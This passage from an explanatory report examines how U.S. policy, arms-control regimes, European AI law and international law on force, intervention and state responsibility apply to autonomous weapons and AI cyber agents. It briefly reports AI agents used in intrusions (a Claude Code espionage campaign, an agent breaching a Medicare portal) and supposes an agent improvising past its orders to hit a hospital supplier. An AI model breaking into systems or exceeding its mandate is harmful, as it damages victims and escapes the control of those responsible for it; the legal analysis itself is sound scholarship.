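The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses the second kind of comparison. This directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires senior officials to approve some of them, in addition to the ordinary legal review. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, the weapon can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. The process has four steps:

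1. The officials in charge of a weapon decide whether it needs senior review. They are supposed to document any finding that it is exempt. A working group can advise them, but only if they ask.
2. Before formal development, three people must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
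3. Before fielding, the weapon needs approval again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the research chief. They check test results, training and the final legal review. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
4. A modified version must go through both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved.

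"Formal development" begins fairly late (in smaller programmes, after the preliminary design review), so engineers can do a lot of research before they need senior approval. But "fielding" includes any operational use, even of a prototype. An armed service therefore cannot avoid the second approval by sending an experimental weapon straight to a war.

The fourth step would catch the 50 small updates if somebody made the comparison. The directive has no numerical test for a "substantial" difference, and the officials who run the programme would normally be the first to judge whether a difference is substantial. Engineers must test every later change to make sure it has not damaged critical safety features, but that is a technical check, not a new decision about whether the weapon should exist.

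The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the officials who would conduct them requests it. The directive neither defines urgency nor sets an end date for waivers. Even with a waiver, the Army, Navy and other services must still have lawyers review the weapon.

### What the directive exempts

Similar systems can receive very different treatment under the directive, as these examples show.

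| What the system does | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hits one tank that an operator picked on a screen | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Hits tanks in a particular formation that an operator picked | No | The formation is a "specific target group" |
| Searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Yes, twice | A type of tank is not a specific target group |
| Shoots down missiles aimed at an uncrewed boat, under an operator's supervision | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel against equipment |
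| Jams enemy radar by itself | No | The force is non-lethal, non-kinetic and aimed at equipment |
| Breaks into a rival's port computers | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| Recommends targets for crewed bombers | No | It is not a weapon system |

Because the directive excludes cyber tools, an AI agent could enter 400 foreign networks without any of these officials approving it as an autonomous weapon. Other rules might apply, such as the legal review that triggers a notice to Congress under section 396. The directive also doesn't cover systems that recommend targets, though they may do more to determine who dies than a system that guides a drone for its last kilometre.

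The exemption for uncrewed vessels is broader than the one for crewed ships. An autonomous weapon on a crewed ship is exempt only when intercepting an attack too fast or too large for people to handle, but the directive sets no such condition for weapons that defend uncrewed boats and vehicles. A fleet of robotic patrol boats that returns fire in a disputed strait might therefore need no senior review, as long as an operator can intervene and the weapons target equipment. The directive does not specify whether a boat with people aboard counts as equipment.

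The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on what the military intends. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that some weapons can operate with full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can find and track targets and carry out a whole mission. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether it attacks. The military could change that policy without changing the drone. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would then require senior review, but an outsider couldn't tell from looking at the drone that its legal category had changed.

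Even a clear order can become unclear during a mission. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt them one by one, they might be finishing the attack a person authorised or choosing new targets that resemble the old ones.

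Autonomous weapons of this kind are older than current AI. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters without an operator. It recognised a radar by its signal, which is a much simpler task than telling a soldier from a farmer. AI lets software try to recognise more kinds of targets, so in more missions a weapon is "semi-autonomous" because of policy rather than a technical limit.

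### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 6 September at the latest, to review and update Directive 3000.09.

No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so nobody outside the government can yet assess what the rewrite changes. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the text without releasing it. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some legislators may know more than the public.

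The Pentagon might shorten the approvals or widen the exemptions, since the memorandum aims to speed up adoption. Or it could keep the approvals and only clarify the definitions, as Just Security recommends. Just Security says the department should explain how tightly an operator must define a group of targets. It also recommends that the categories cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, because a rule about individual weapons fits badly when the important choices happen elsewhere in a network.

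The directive is internal policy, so the department can loosen it without a vote in Congress, although some legislators want to write parts of it into law. It became more important after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" might not be able to object to a breach of the directive, because breaking a department's own policy does not always break the law.

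### Counting soldiers in an army of drones

Arms agreements depend on numbers that other countries can check. The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, aims to prevent one country from preparing a surprise attack under cover of an exercise. Its 2011 version commits a state to give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise on land that reaches any of these levels:

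- 9,000 troops, including support troops
- 250 battle tanks
- 500 armoured combat vehicles
- 250 artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 100 mm calibre

Smaller limits apply to landings from the sea and air. If an exercise reaches 13,000 troops, the host must also invite foreign observers.

The Vienna Document has no separate threshold for drones. Suppose an exercise involves 7,000 ordinary troops and 3,000 attack drones in the air at once. If each drone needs its own operator, the total is 10,000 troops, and the state must give notice. If software lets one operator supervise 20 drones, the exercise needs only 150 operators. The total falls to 7,150, well below the threshold, although the number of drones has not changed.

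AI matters more here than under the War Powers Resolution, because a troop count still includes remote pilots, but an autonomous system has no pilot to include.

The other limits would not reliably cover this force. An attack drone is neither a tank nor a 100 mm gun. States report aircraft sorties as a detail of an exercise that already requires notice, so 1,000 drone flights alone would not trigger a notice. European arms control has defined tanks by their weight and gun, not their crew, so a heavy uncrewed tank might count as a tank, but a small robot with an anti-tank missile would not.

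States found ways around the Vienna Document's troop thresholds long before they had military AI. Exercises that begin without warning to the troops involved are exempt from advance notice. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, 300 below the level at which they had to invite observers, while several Western governments thought the real number was far higher. The document has also largely stopped working between Russia and the West since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its failure to count drones therefore matters little for now, but a new agreement that used the same troop thresholds would have the same gap.

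### Armed drones as aircraft or missiles

The UN asks governments to voluntarily report their imports and exports of major weapons each year to its Register of Conventional Arms, which dates from 1991. In 2016, government experts recommended explicitly adding armed drones to the category for combat aircraft. This change fits large drones that launch missiles better than drones that destroy themselves by crashing into their targets, because the definition describes an aircraft that uses weapons rather than one that is itself a weapon.

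The register does not record autonomy. If a country imports 500 surveillance drones and later installs software that lets them direct attacks, it has no new shipment to report. A remotely piloted drone and a fully autonomous one of the same type would also have identical entries.

The Missile Technology Control Regime shows how much a government can change by reinterpreting a category. The regime is an informal understanding among 35 countries, not a treaty. Its members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. This covered large American drones such as the Reaper, which the regime groups with missiles even though they fly and land like aeroplanes.

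In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat drones slower than 800 km/h as less sensitive, which exempted the Reaper from the presumption. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review exports of large drones as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The United States reinterpreted the regime because it wanted to sell more drones and compete with countries outside the regime, such as China. The members had not amended the regime, which they can do only by consensus, and the decision was not a response to new AI in the Reaper.

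### National security exclusions in AI law

The two main European instruments on AI largely leave out military and intelligence uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on how dangerous it is. A facial recognition program can fall outside the Act when an intelligence service uses it only for national security, but the Act applies if the police use the same program to look for thieves.

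The EU's member states had a constitutional reason for the exclusion, since the EU treaties leave national security to them. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a company cannot escape the Act by selling the same product to an army and a supermarket. But the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it can benefit a private contractor as well as a ministry. This wording probably rules out an argument that succeeded in 2020, when the EU's Court of Justice held that an older privacy law applied even when a government ordered phone companies to pass data to intelligence agencies.

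The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence completely. Countries that join it also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. For a person whom an intelligence service has profiled, this condition mainly restates existing rights. The country does not have to carry out the convention's additional duties, such as assessing an AI system's risks in advance.

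Neither exclusion makes a military or intelligence use of AI lawful. A drone strike is still subject to the laws of war, and a secret file on a protester is still subject to the European Convention on Human Rights. But the exclusions remove the earlier review, in which someone must document and test the system before it harms anyone. As with American surveillance, the government is also the first to judge whether its purpose is national security.

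### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons could fill some of these gaps. It would most likely be a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose existing protocols restrict weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the members told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after the drafting ends whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open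 to negotiating one. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the states that opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

The disagreement is partly about whether new law is necessary. Russia argues that the existing laws of war cover these weapons, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. Most participating governments reply that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting decisions in mind. Russia's argument would be more convincing if most states carried out Article 36 reviews and shared the results, since those reviews are supposed to check a new weapon against existing law before its first use.

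The drafters will start from a report that the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute, including the deletion of important paragraphs, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report still contains a working definition, which is broader than the Pentagon's exemptions in that it does not depend on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that "What matters is what a system is capable of doing". The group had considered definitions based on purpose but not adopted them.

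Under that test, a drone that can select and attack targets by itself is an autonomous weapon even if the army's policy requires an operator to approve each attack. The Pentagon might treat the same drone as semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review. A definition based on purpose would have let every government do the same.

Several kinds of system would still fall outside the Geneva definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, described a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target", and the chair used the same three verbs in September. Software that identifies and selects a target but leaves a person to fire falls outside because it does only two of the three. A swarm that attacks a particular formation chosen by soldiers also falls outside, but a swarm that hunts for any member of a class of targets is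 covered. AI agents that attack computer networks probably fall outside too, since the convention deals with conventional weapons. The convention also applies only in armed conflict, so it would not cover armed drones that patrol a border in peacetime.

The definition could also change. Türkiye's delegate stressed that it is descriptive and does not limit future understandings, and opposed basing a binding treaty on the group's work. Governments that want fewer of their weapons covered can therefore propose a purpose-based test again in 2027.

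A definition based on capability is harder to manipulate than one based on purpose, but harder to verify. Satellites could count missile launchers for SALT I because a launcher is large and stays recognisable. Two drones from the same production line can look identical even if only one has the software to choose its own targets, and a government can install that software after an inspector has left. Türkiye has already said that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

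## When does international law treat an operation as force, armed attack or forbidden intervention?

Rules on hostilities, searches and new weapons mostly concern a government's duties to its own legislators, judges and lawyers. International law also has thresholds that determine how a state may respond to another state's operation against it. A state may fight back if another state bombs its port, but if the operation only corrupts the port's scheduling data, the victim's rights depend on which of four levels the operation reaches. Governments disagree about where most of those levels begin.

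### Four levels of unlawful conduct

| Level | Test | Main authority | Strongest lawful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sovereignty | Harmful effects on another state's territory, or interference with functions that belong to its government | Customary law, according to most states that have published a view | Countermeasures |
| Forbidden intervention | Coercion over a matter that each state may decide for itself | The *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986 | Countermeasures |
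| Use of force | Effects comparable to those of conventional force | Article 2(4) of the UN Charter | Countermeasures |
| Armed attack | One of the gravest uses of force | Article 51 of the Charter and *Nicaragua* | Force in self-defence |

A victim state may always reply with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats. It may also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that become lawful because they aim to make the other state stop its own unlawful conduct or pay reparations. Disabling a server in that state is one example. Countermeasures may not involve force, so most governments accept that a state has no right to use force in reply to a use of force too small to be an armed attack. The United States holds instead that any unlawful use of force permits self-defence, and so treats force and armed attack as the same threshold.

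Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that involves neither force nor coercion can still break international law by violating another state's sovereignty. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that international law has no specific rule against such violations by cyber means. On that view, an intrusion that is neither coercive nor forceful is generally lawful, so the victim may not take countermeasures. Few governments have followed Britain. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Estonia, surveyed NATO's 32 members and found that 27 had published a position by early 2026, alone or through a joint EU declaration. Most allies treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Outside NATO, Thailand stated in July 2025 that an operation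 can be unlawful even if it falls short of force, as CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports.

Supporters of the rule disagree about how much harm an operation must cause to break it. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, considers it clear that non-trivial physical damage or injury is enough, and finds that the prevailing view also includes permanent loss of function. France treats any cyberattack on its digital systems as a violation, while New Zealand does not treat every unauthorised intrusion as one, according to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre.

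An operation can also breach sovereignty without doing any harm, if it interferes with something only a government may do, such as running elections or enforcing the law. Schmitt applies this to police software that breaks into criminals' computers abroad without the other country's consent. Under the American programme of August 2026, vetted companies disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers. By Schmitt's reasoning, this would breach the sovereignty of any country that had not agreed to it. The programme bans operations that amount to force, but that ban would not prevent such breaches.

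### Scale and effects

In the 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels received weapons from Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in 1986, holding that only "the most grave" uses of force are armed attacks and that "scale and effects" separate them from lesser incidents. Supplying weapons to rebels was not grave enough, so El Salvador had suffered no armed attack and no other state could lawfully use force to defend it. The court also found that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, and had intervened unlawfully by funding them.

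The judges were comparing raids and arms shipments. To apply the law to computers, experts convened by the CCDCOE wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, first published in 2013 and expanded in 2017. It does not bind states. Michael Schmitt, the law professor who directed the project, explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* that the experts borrowed "scale and effects" for the lower threshold, the use of force, as well. For operations that break nothing and hurt nobody, they listed factors to consider:

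- how severe the consequences are
- how soon they appear, and how directly they follow from the operation
- how far the operation intrudes into the target's systems
- whether anyone can measure the harm
- whether the operation has a military character, and how deeply a state is involved
- whether international law generally permits acts of that kind, as it does propaganda

In the port example, nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, so the severity is modest unless food or medicine runs short. Most of the other factors point towards force, because a state is responsible, the delays begin within hours, the intruder is deep inside the port's systems and the port can count its losses. The manual gives the factors no fixed weights, so competent lawyers could disagree about whether the operation is a use of force.

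Some governments now accept that an operation can count as force without causing physical damage. Norway has written that sabotage of a country's financial system could qualify. France says that "considerable physical or economic damage" could even make a cyberattack an armed attack, and Singapore gives the example of a long outage of critical infrastructure. Finland is more cautious, saying that an armed attack "must have caused death, injury or substantial material damage" and that financial collapse needs more thought. CCDCOE's *Self-defence* reproduces Finland's position along with many others.

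Victim states have been more cautious than these statements suggest. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, by 2022 no state had called a non-destructive operation against its own critical infrastructure a use of force. Making this claim invites domestic demands for a forceful response and may restrict what the government's own hackers can do.

### Acts that fall between the levels

In 2012 intruders attacked 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. If a state was responsible, it probably breached Saudi sovereignty, because the company had to replace hard drives. An AI agent that deleted the same files, then found and deleted the backups, might do more harm without ruining any drives. Lawyers would disagree about whether that even breached sovereignty.

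Governments and experts also disagree about whether deleting or corrupting data in wartime counts as an "attack". Under the law of armed conflict, an "attack" triggers the duties to spare civilians, and its threshold is separate from that of an "armed attack". Some count only operations likely to cause injury or physical damage, while others would include the corruption of data alone, according to law professor Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, professors at the Netherlands Defence Academy, warn in the institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that this uncertainty may encourage states to design AI operations that stay just below the "attack" threshold.

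Reversible disruption is also hard to classify. An agent could encrypt the port's data and restore it a month later. France regards limited or reversible effects as a reason not to call a use of force an armed attack, and a temporary outage falls short of the permanent loss of function that many lawyers look for in a breach of sovereignty. The operation could still be forbidden intervention, depending on the motive. In Schmitt's example, a state attacks another country's only international port with ransomware. The state is coercing the government over policy if it wants to force the country to ship goods through the attacker's logistics network, but not if it just wants money.

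Most influence campaigns persuade people instead of coercing a government. The Court in *Nicaragua* made coercion the essence of intervention but did not define it closely. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought it meant forcing a state to do something, or to refrain from it, against its will. A minority thought depriving the state of control over the matter was enough, and Australia uses similar wording. Changing vote counts is coercive on either view. Flooding voters with AI-written lies usually isn't coercive on the majority's narrower view, because people can still vote as they like. Sending more messages and personalising them may sway more voters, but that doesn't make them coercive under the narrower definition, which depends on the kind of pressure. A forged notice that polling stations have closed is a harder case, because it stops people from voting rather than changing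 their minds.

No general rule of international law forbids espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to break into companies and government agencies and extract data with little human supervision. Most lawyers think copying data is not unlawful in itself, no matter how much of the work software does. A state that reads the law as broadly as France does might still treat the break-in as a breach of sovereignty. The practical problem for the victim is that an intruder who gains access to spy can later use it for sabotage.

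### Automated countermeasures

Software that strikes back at an intruder (a "hack-back") usually enters computers in another country, so it needs a legal justification. The most likely justification is that it is a countermeasure.

Software would have trouble meeting the conditions for a lawful countermeasure. A countermeasure must respond to an unlawful act by a state, so the software would have to determine whether a state is behind an intrusion, and which one. The harm the countermeasure does must be in proportion to the harm suffered. The UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the standard statement of the rules on state responsibility, thinks the victim should normally call on the other state to stop and give notice before acting. Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States reject a strict duty of notice when a warning would defeat the countermeasure's purpose or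 reveal secret capabilities. Their position allows a fast response, but in the Commission's view a state that acts on a mistaken assessment does so at its own risk.

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, would give defenders some leeway on proportionality if they map an adversary's networks in advance, use a second system to monitor the first, help repair accidental damage and regularly review the software's performance. This would reward careful design, but Margulies acknowledges that a duty to take these precautions is partly a proposal for what the law should become. Mapping networks in advance also means breaking into them in peacetime, which their owner may see as preparation for an attack.

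A state that doesn't know who attacked it can instead plead necessity. Necessity justifies a response that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "grave and imminent peril", provided the response does not seriously harm another country's essential interests. Software would have to recognise such a peril, although lawyers have never agreed on a definition.

### When many small attacks count as one

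International lawyers call the aggregation of attacks the "accumulation of events" doctrine. It could prevent a state from splitting one campaign into many small operations to deny its victim the right of self-defence. The doctrine also helps the victim justify the timing of its response. A state may use force to stop an attack but not to punish one that has ended, and a series that will probably continue is easier to describe as an attack in progress.

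The International Court of Justice has never upheld a claim of self-defence on the basis that several smaller attacks together amounted to an armed attack, but it has repeatedly left that possibility open. In *Nicaragua*, it considered whether certain cross-border incursions amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, but had too little information to decide. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, over the Tanker War clashes, the United States relied on a pattern of Iranian attacks, but the Court held that the incidents were not an armed attack "even taken cumulatively". Two years later, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the Court mentioned that a series of raids might be considered cumulatively, but decided that Congo was not responsible for them. The judges would probably not have discussed incidents together if their combined effect could never matter,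 but this is an inference from what they left open.

France openly accepts the doctrine, and its 2019 position is that cyberattacks too small to be armed attacks in isolation can together amount to one if their accumulated effects are grave enough. NATO's leaders endorsed the idea for cyber operations at their Brussels summit in 2021. Defense One (2021) pointed to British and French statements in support but found it unclear why the other 28 members had agreed. The British statement is weaker than the French one because it holds that brief operations might "collectively constitute an internationally wrongful act justifying a response", which could mean countermeasures rather than force.

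Paul Ducheine, a military lawyer at the NATO Defense College, would go further. In the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026), he imagines three incidents that hit Europe on one day in 2031: destructive malware in a phone update, ransomware on the railways and sabotage of a power link between Sweden and Denmark. The evidence points to Belarusian internet addresses, a hacking group with ties to Russian intelligence, and operatives with Russian and Belarusian diplomatic credentials. None of the incidents is likely to be an armed attack on its own. Ducheine would let NATO add up the effects, the victims and the attackers to decide whether the incidents together amount to one, if the attackers shared a goal or took part in a coordinated campaign.

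The main objection to accumulation is that it widens the right to use force. A government that wants to strike can decide for itself which older incidents to add to the latest small one, and may then claim a right to respond to the total. In 1964 Britain bombed a fort in Yemen after a series of raids on territory it protected, and called the bombing self-defence. The UN Security Council deplored the attack and condemned reprisals as incompatible with the Charter. Brazil raised a related concern about cyberspace in 2021, warning that uncertainty over who carried out an attack could lead to "low impact persistent unilateral military action" that other states cannot check.

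Accumulation, which treats a series of smaller incidents as one armed attack, also has limits against AI-enabled campaigns. If 400 intrusions only copy files, together they are still espionage. Shutting a small factory for a day in each intrusion could make the total grave enough to qualify, but only for states that accept economic harm as a form of armed attack. The victim must also show that the incidents are connected. Investigators often link intrusions by reused code, but an AI agent can write new code each time.

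Even a series of intrusions that amounts to an armed attack doesn't automatically permit force. O'Meara (2025) explains in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that force must be a last resort, so a state that can end the danger by repairing its software may have to do that instead. If all 400 intrusions used the same flaw and the victim could fix it in a day, the case for using force would be weak.

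### Who is responsible for what an AI agent does?

A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for a private group's operation if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua* the Court set a demanding test for control. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but it was not responsible for their abuses because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test, "overall control" of an organised group, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use that test for state responsibility.

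An AI agent does not have to pass either test, because the law treats it as a tool that people build and decide to use. Schmitt argues that if a military unit launches an agent, the operation is the state's own act, even if no one could have foreseen the consequences. A government therefore cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that no official chose the target.

If an intelligence service gives an AI agent to a criminal gang, the state's responsibility for the gang's attacks depends on how far it controls the gang's operations. If the service hosts the agent on its own servers and can change its instructions at any moment, that could amount to closer control than the United States had over the contras. If the service hands over a copy and keeps no control over it, the gang's attacks may not be the state's acts. But the state might still have acted unlawfully by supplying the agent,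 as the United States did by arming and training the contras.

A state is not responsible for what a private company's AI agent does merely because the company is based there. It is responsible only if it instructed or controlled the operation. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, the company's nationality alone did not make the United States responsible. Most NATO allies think a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations, but Britain and the United States say this duty is not yet binding in cyberspace.

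### Proving who acted

A clear rule on responsibility helps only if the victim can prove the facts. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States blamed Iran for a 1987 missile strike on the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker, but the Court held that the United States had not proved its case. Cyber operations are often harder to trace than missiles.

AI could make attacks even harder to trace if agents keep rewriting their code. But an attacker who rents a commercial model leaves records with the company that runs it, which is how Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign in detail. Attackers can avoid leaving these records by running an open model on their own computers.

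A government that names a culprit has no legal duty to publish its evidence, although several NATO allies think openness helps cooperation. Secrecy protects sources, but other states then cannot check a claim that may justify countermeasures or even war.

### When the agent improvises

Suppose the agent told to disrupt a rival's logistics shuts down the hospitals' supplier. Whether it matters that the official never intended this depends on the rule. A state can violate another's sovereignty unintentionally, and Schmitt thinks this is fair because the state that gave up control should bear the consequences of mistakes. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* finds that the prohibition on force does not generally require intent either. If many patients died, the state could have used force unlawfully even though nobody had considered the hospitals.

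Intervention is different because it requires coercion, and coercion implies a purpose. If an AI agent on a spying mission accidentally paralysed a ministry, the state that sent it would not have intervened unlawfully, although it might have breached the other state's sovereignty. But an official who tells an agent to "put pressure on the government until it drops the tariff" has ordered coercion, even if the agent chooses which computers to attack.

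It is less clear whether an armed attack requires intent. In *Oil Platforms* the Court noted the lack of proof that Iran had laid a mine with the specific intention of harming American ships. A state whose agent caused a disaster could cite that reasoning to argue that the victim state had no right to use force. Critics of the judgment argue that a state under fire cannot investigate what the attacker intended. Even without a right to use force, the victim state could claim reparations if the other state had broken a different rule.

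A defending state can also be mistaken about the facts or the law. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought that a reasonable error about the facts would excuse force in self-defence, but most would not excuse a mistaken countermeasure. Schmitt considers the law on such errors unsettled and doubts that a mistake should excuse a violation unless the rule requires intent. No state can plead a mistake about the law, such as where the threshold of armed attack lies. If a state's automated defence used force because the state had misread "armed attack", the state would therefore be in breach, even if the system had identified the attacker correctly.

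### Does AI need new law?

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues in *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) that AI and other new technologies are lowering the threshold for cyberattacks and conflict, and it calls for international rules that keep pace. Western governments mostly disagree with China about the remedy. Austria saw "no need" for a new binding instrument on cyber activities, according to CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)* (2024), and no NATO ally in the 2026 survey called for a new treaty.

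Schmitt argues against new law on the ground that the rules on sovereignty and intervention apply the same way whether a person or a program carries out an operation. Autonomy makes consequences harder to predict, but Schmitt regards the resulting problems as "dilemmas of fact, not law". A workshop of scholars in November 2025, which focused on the law of armed conflict, reached a similar conclusion. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), some participants thought AI changes the degree of cyber operations but not their kind. Others replied that attacks may soon become too frequent for states to fix the weaknesses that the attacks exploit, and wanted lawyers to revisit their conclusions as the technology develops.

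Pouw and Pijpers try to separate the problems AI adds from those that come from vague law, the nature of cyberspace, or the use of AI in any kind of military operation. They suspect that AI adds a problem of its own when it runs offensive cyber operations, but they describe it only in outline. Software can act across many networks and time zones at once, so the people who planned an operation may lose track of it.

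Schmitt seems right that AI does not put an operation outside the law, but a difference in degree can matter a great deal when the law depends on thresholds. A vague threshold does limited harm if operations near it are rare. If AI agents let a government run hundreds a year, its victims will much more often have to choose between doing nothing and risking an unlawful response. Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák similarly argue in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that AI does not make existing law obsolete but changes the conditions in which it has to work.

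States could clarify the thresholds without a treaty by publishing how they would classify particular kinds of harm, but many have an interest in not doing so. In the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Jeff Biller, who teaches cyber law at the US Air Force Academy, predicts that states will keep affirming that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations while avoiding details that would restrict their own. Biller adds that automation may force them to settle some of those details internally, because engineers have to build limits into a system before anyone uses it. The same applies to self-defence, because programmers cannot simply tell a hack-back tool to respond to "grave" attacks. Somebody has to define a grave attack by how much damage it does, to what, and for how long, and the government will probably keep that definition secret.

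## What have real cyber, drone and sabotage campaigns shown?

Governments seldom publish where they draw these lines, so their conduct in real campaigns is better evidence. Four campaigns have enough of a public record to compare: the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges by the Stuxnet worm, a 2025 espionage operation in which AI did most of the hacking, drone flights into NATO countries, and arson and bombings in Europe by people Russia allegedly hired. AI was central only to the espionage operation.

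### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, designed to break the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so nobody outside could steer the worm once it was in. It had to recognise the right equipment and start the sabotage without further orders, so Deeks cites it as an example of a cyber operation with considerable autonomy. That autonomy came from fixed rules written by programmers, not from machine learning.

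The Stuxnet worm could damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by letting pressure build up inside them or by spinning their rotors too fast, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*, a summary of work by Ralph Langner, a German expert on industrial control systems. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) thought the worm could explain so many failures so quickly, but that model of centrifuge often broke anyway. Langner argues in *To kill a centrifuge* that the attackers could have wrecked much more of the plant at once. They apparently preferred slow damage that engineers would blame on bad parts.

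In 2012 the New York Times, citing officials involved in the programme, reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet. Neither government has admitted it. If Stuxnet was a covert action, as press accounts suggest, the president could lawfully have told as few as eight members of Congress.

Stuxnet probably crossed the international threshold for force. The *Tallinn Manual* records that its experts agreed it was a use of force and that some thought it was an armed attack. Iran did not respond immediately because for months it did not know it was under attack. Once the worm became public, Iran's president admitted to trouble with a limited number of centrifuges, but Iran did not claim a right to use force in self-defence. US officials later blamed Iran for disrupting American banks' websites and for the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, so Iran may have retaliated with cyberattacks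 of its own.

The limits that Stuxnet's programmers wrote into it in advance seem to have worked. It spread to about 100,000 computers, by the security company Symantec's count, but sabotaged only equipment that matched a very particular description. To write such limits, attackers must already know the target plant's layout.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code in mid-September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into roughly one target in seven.

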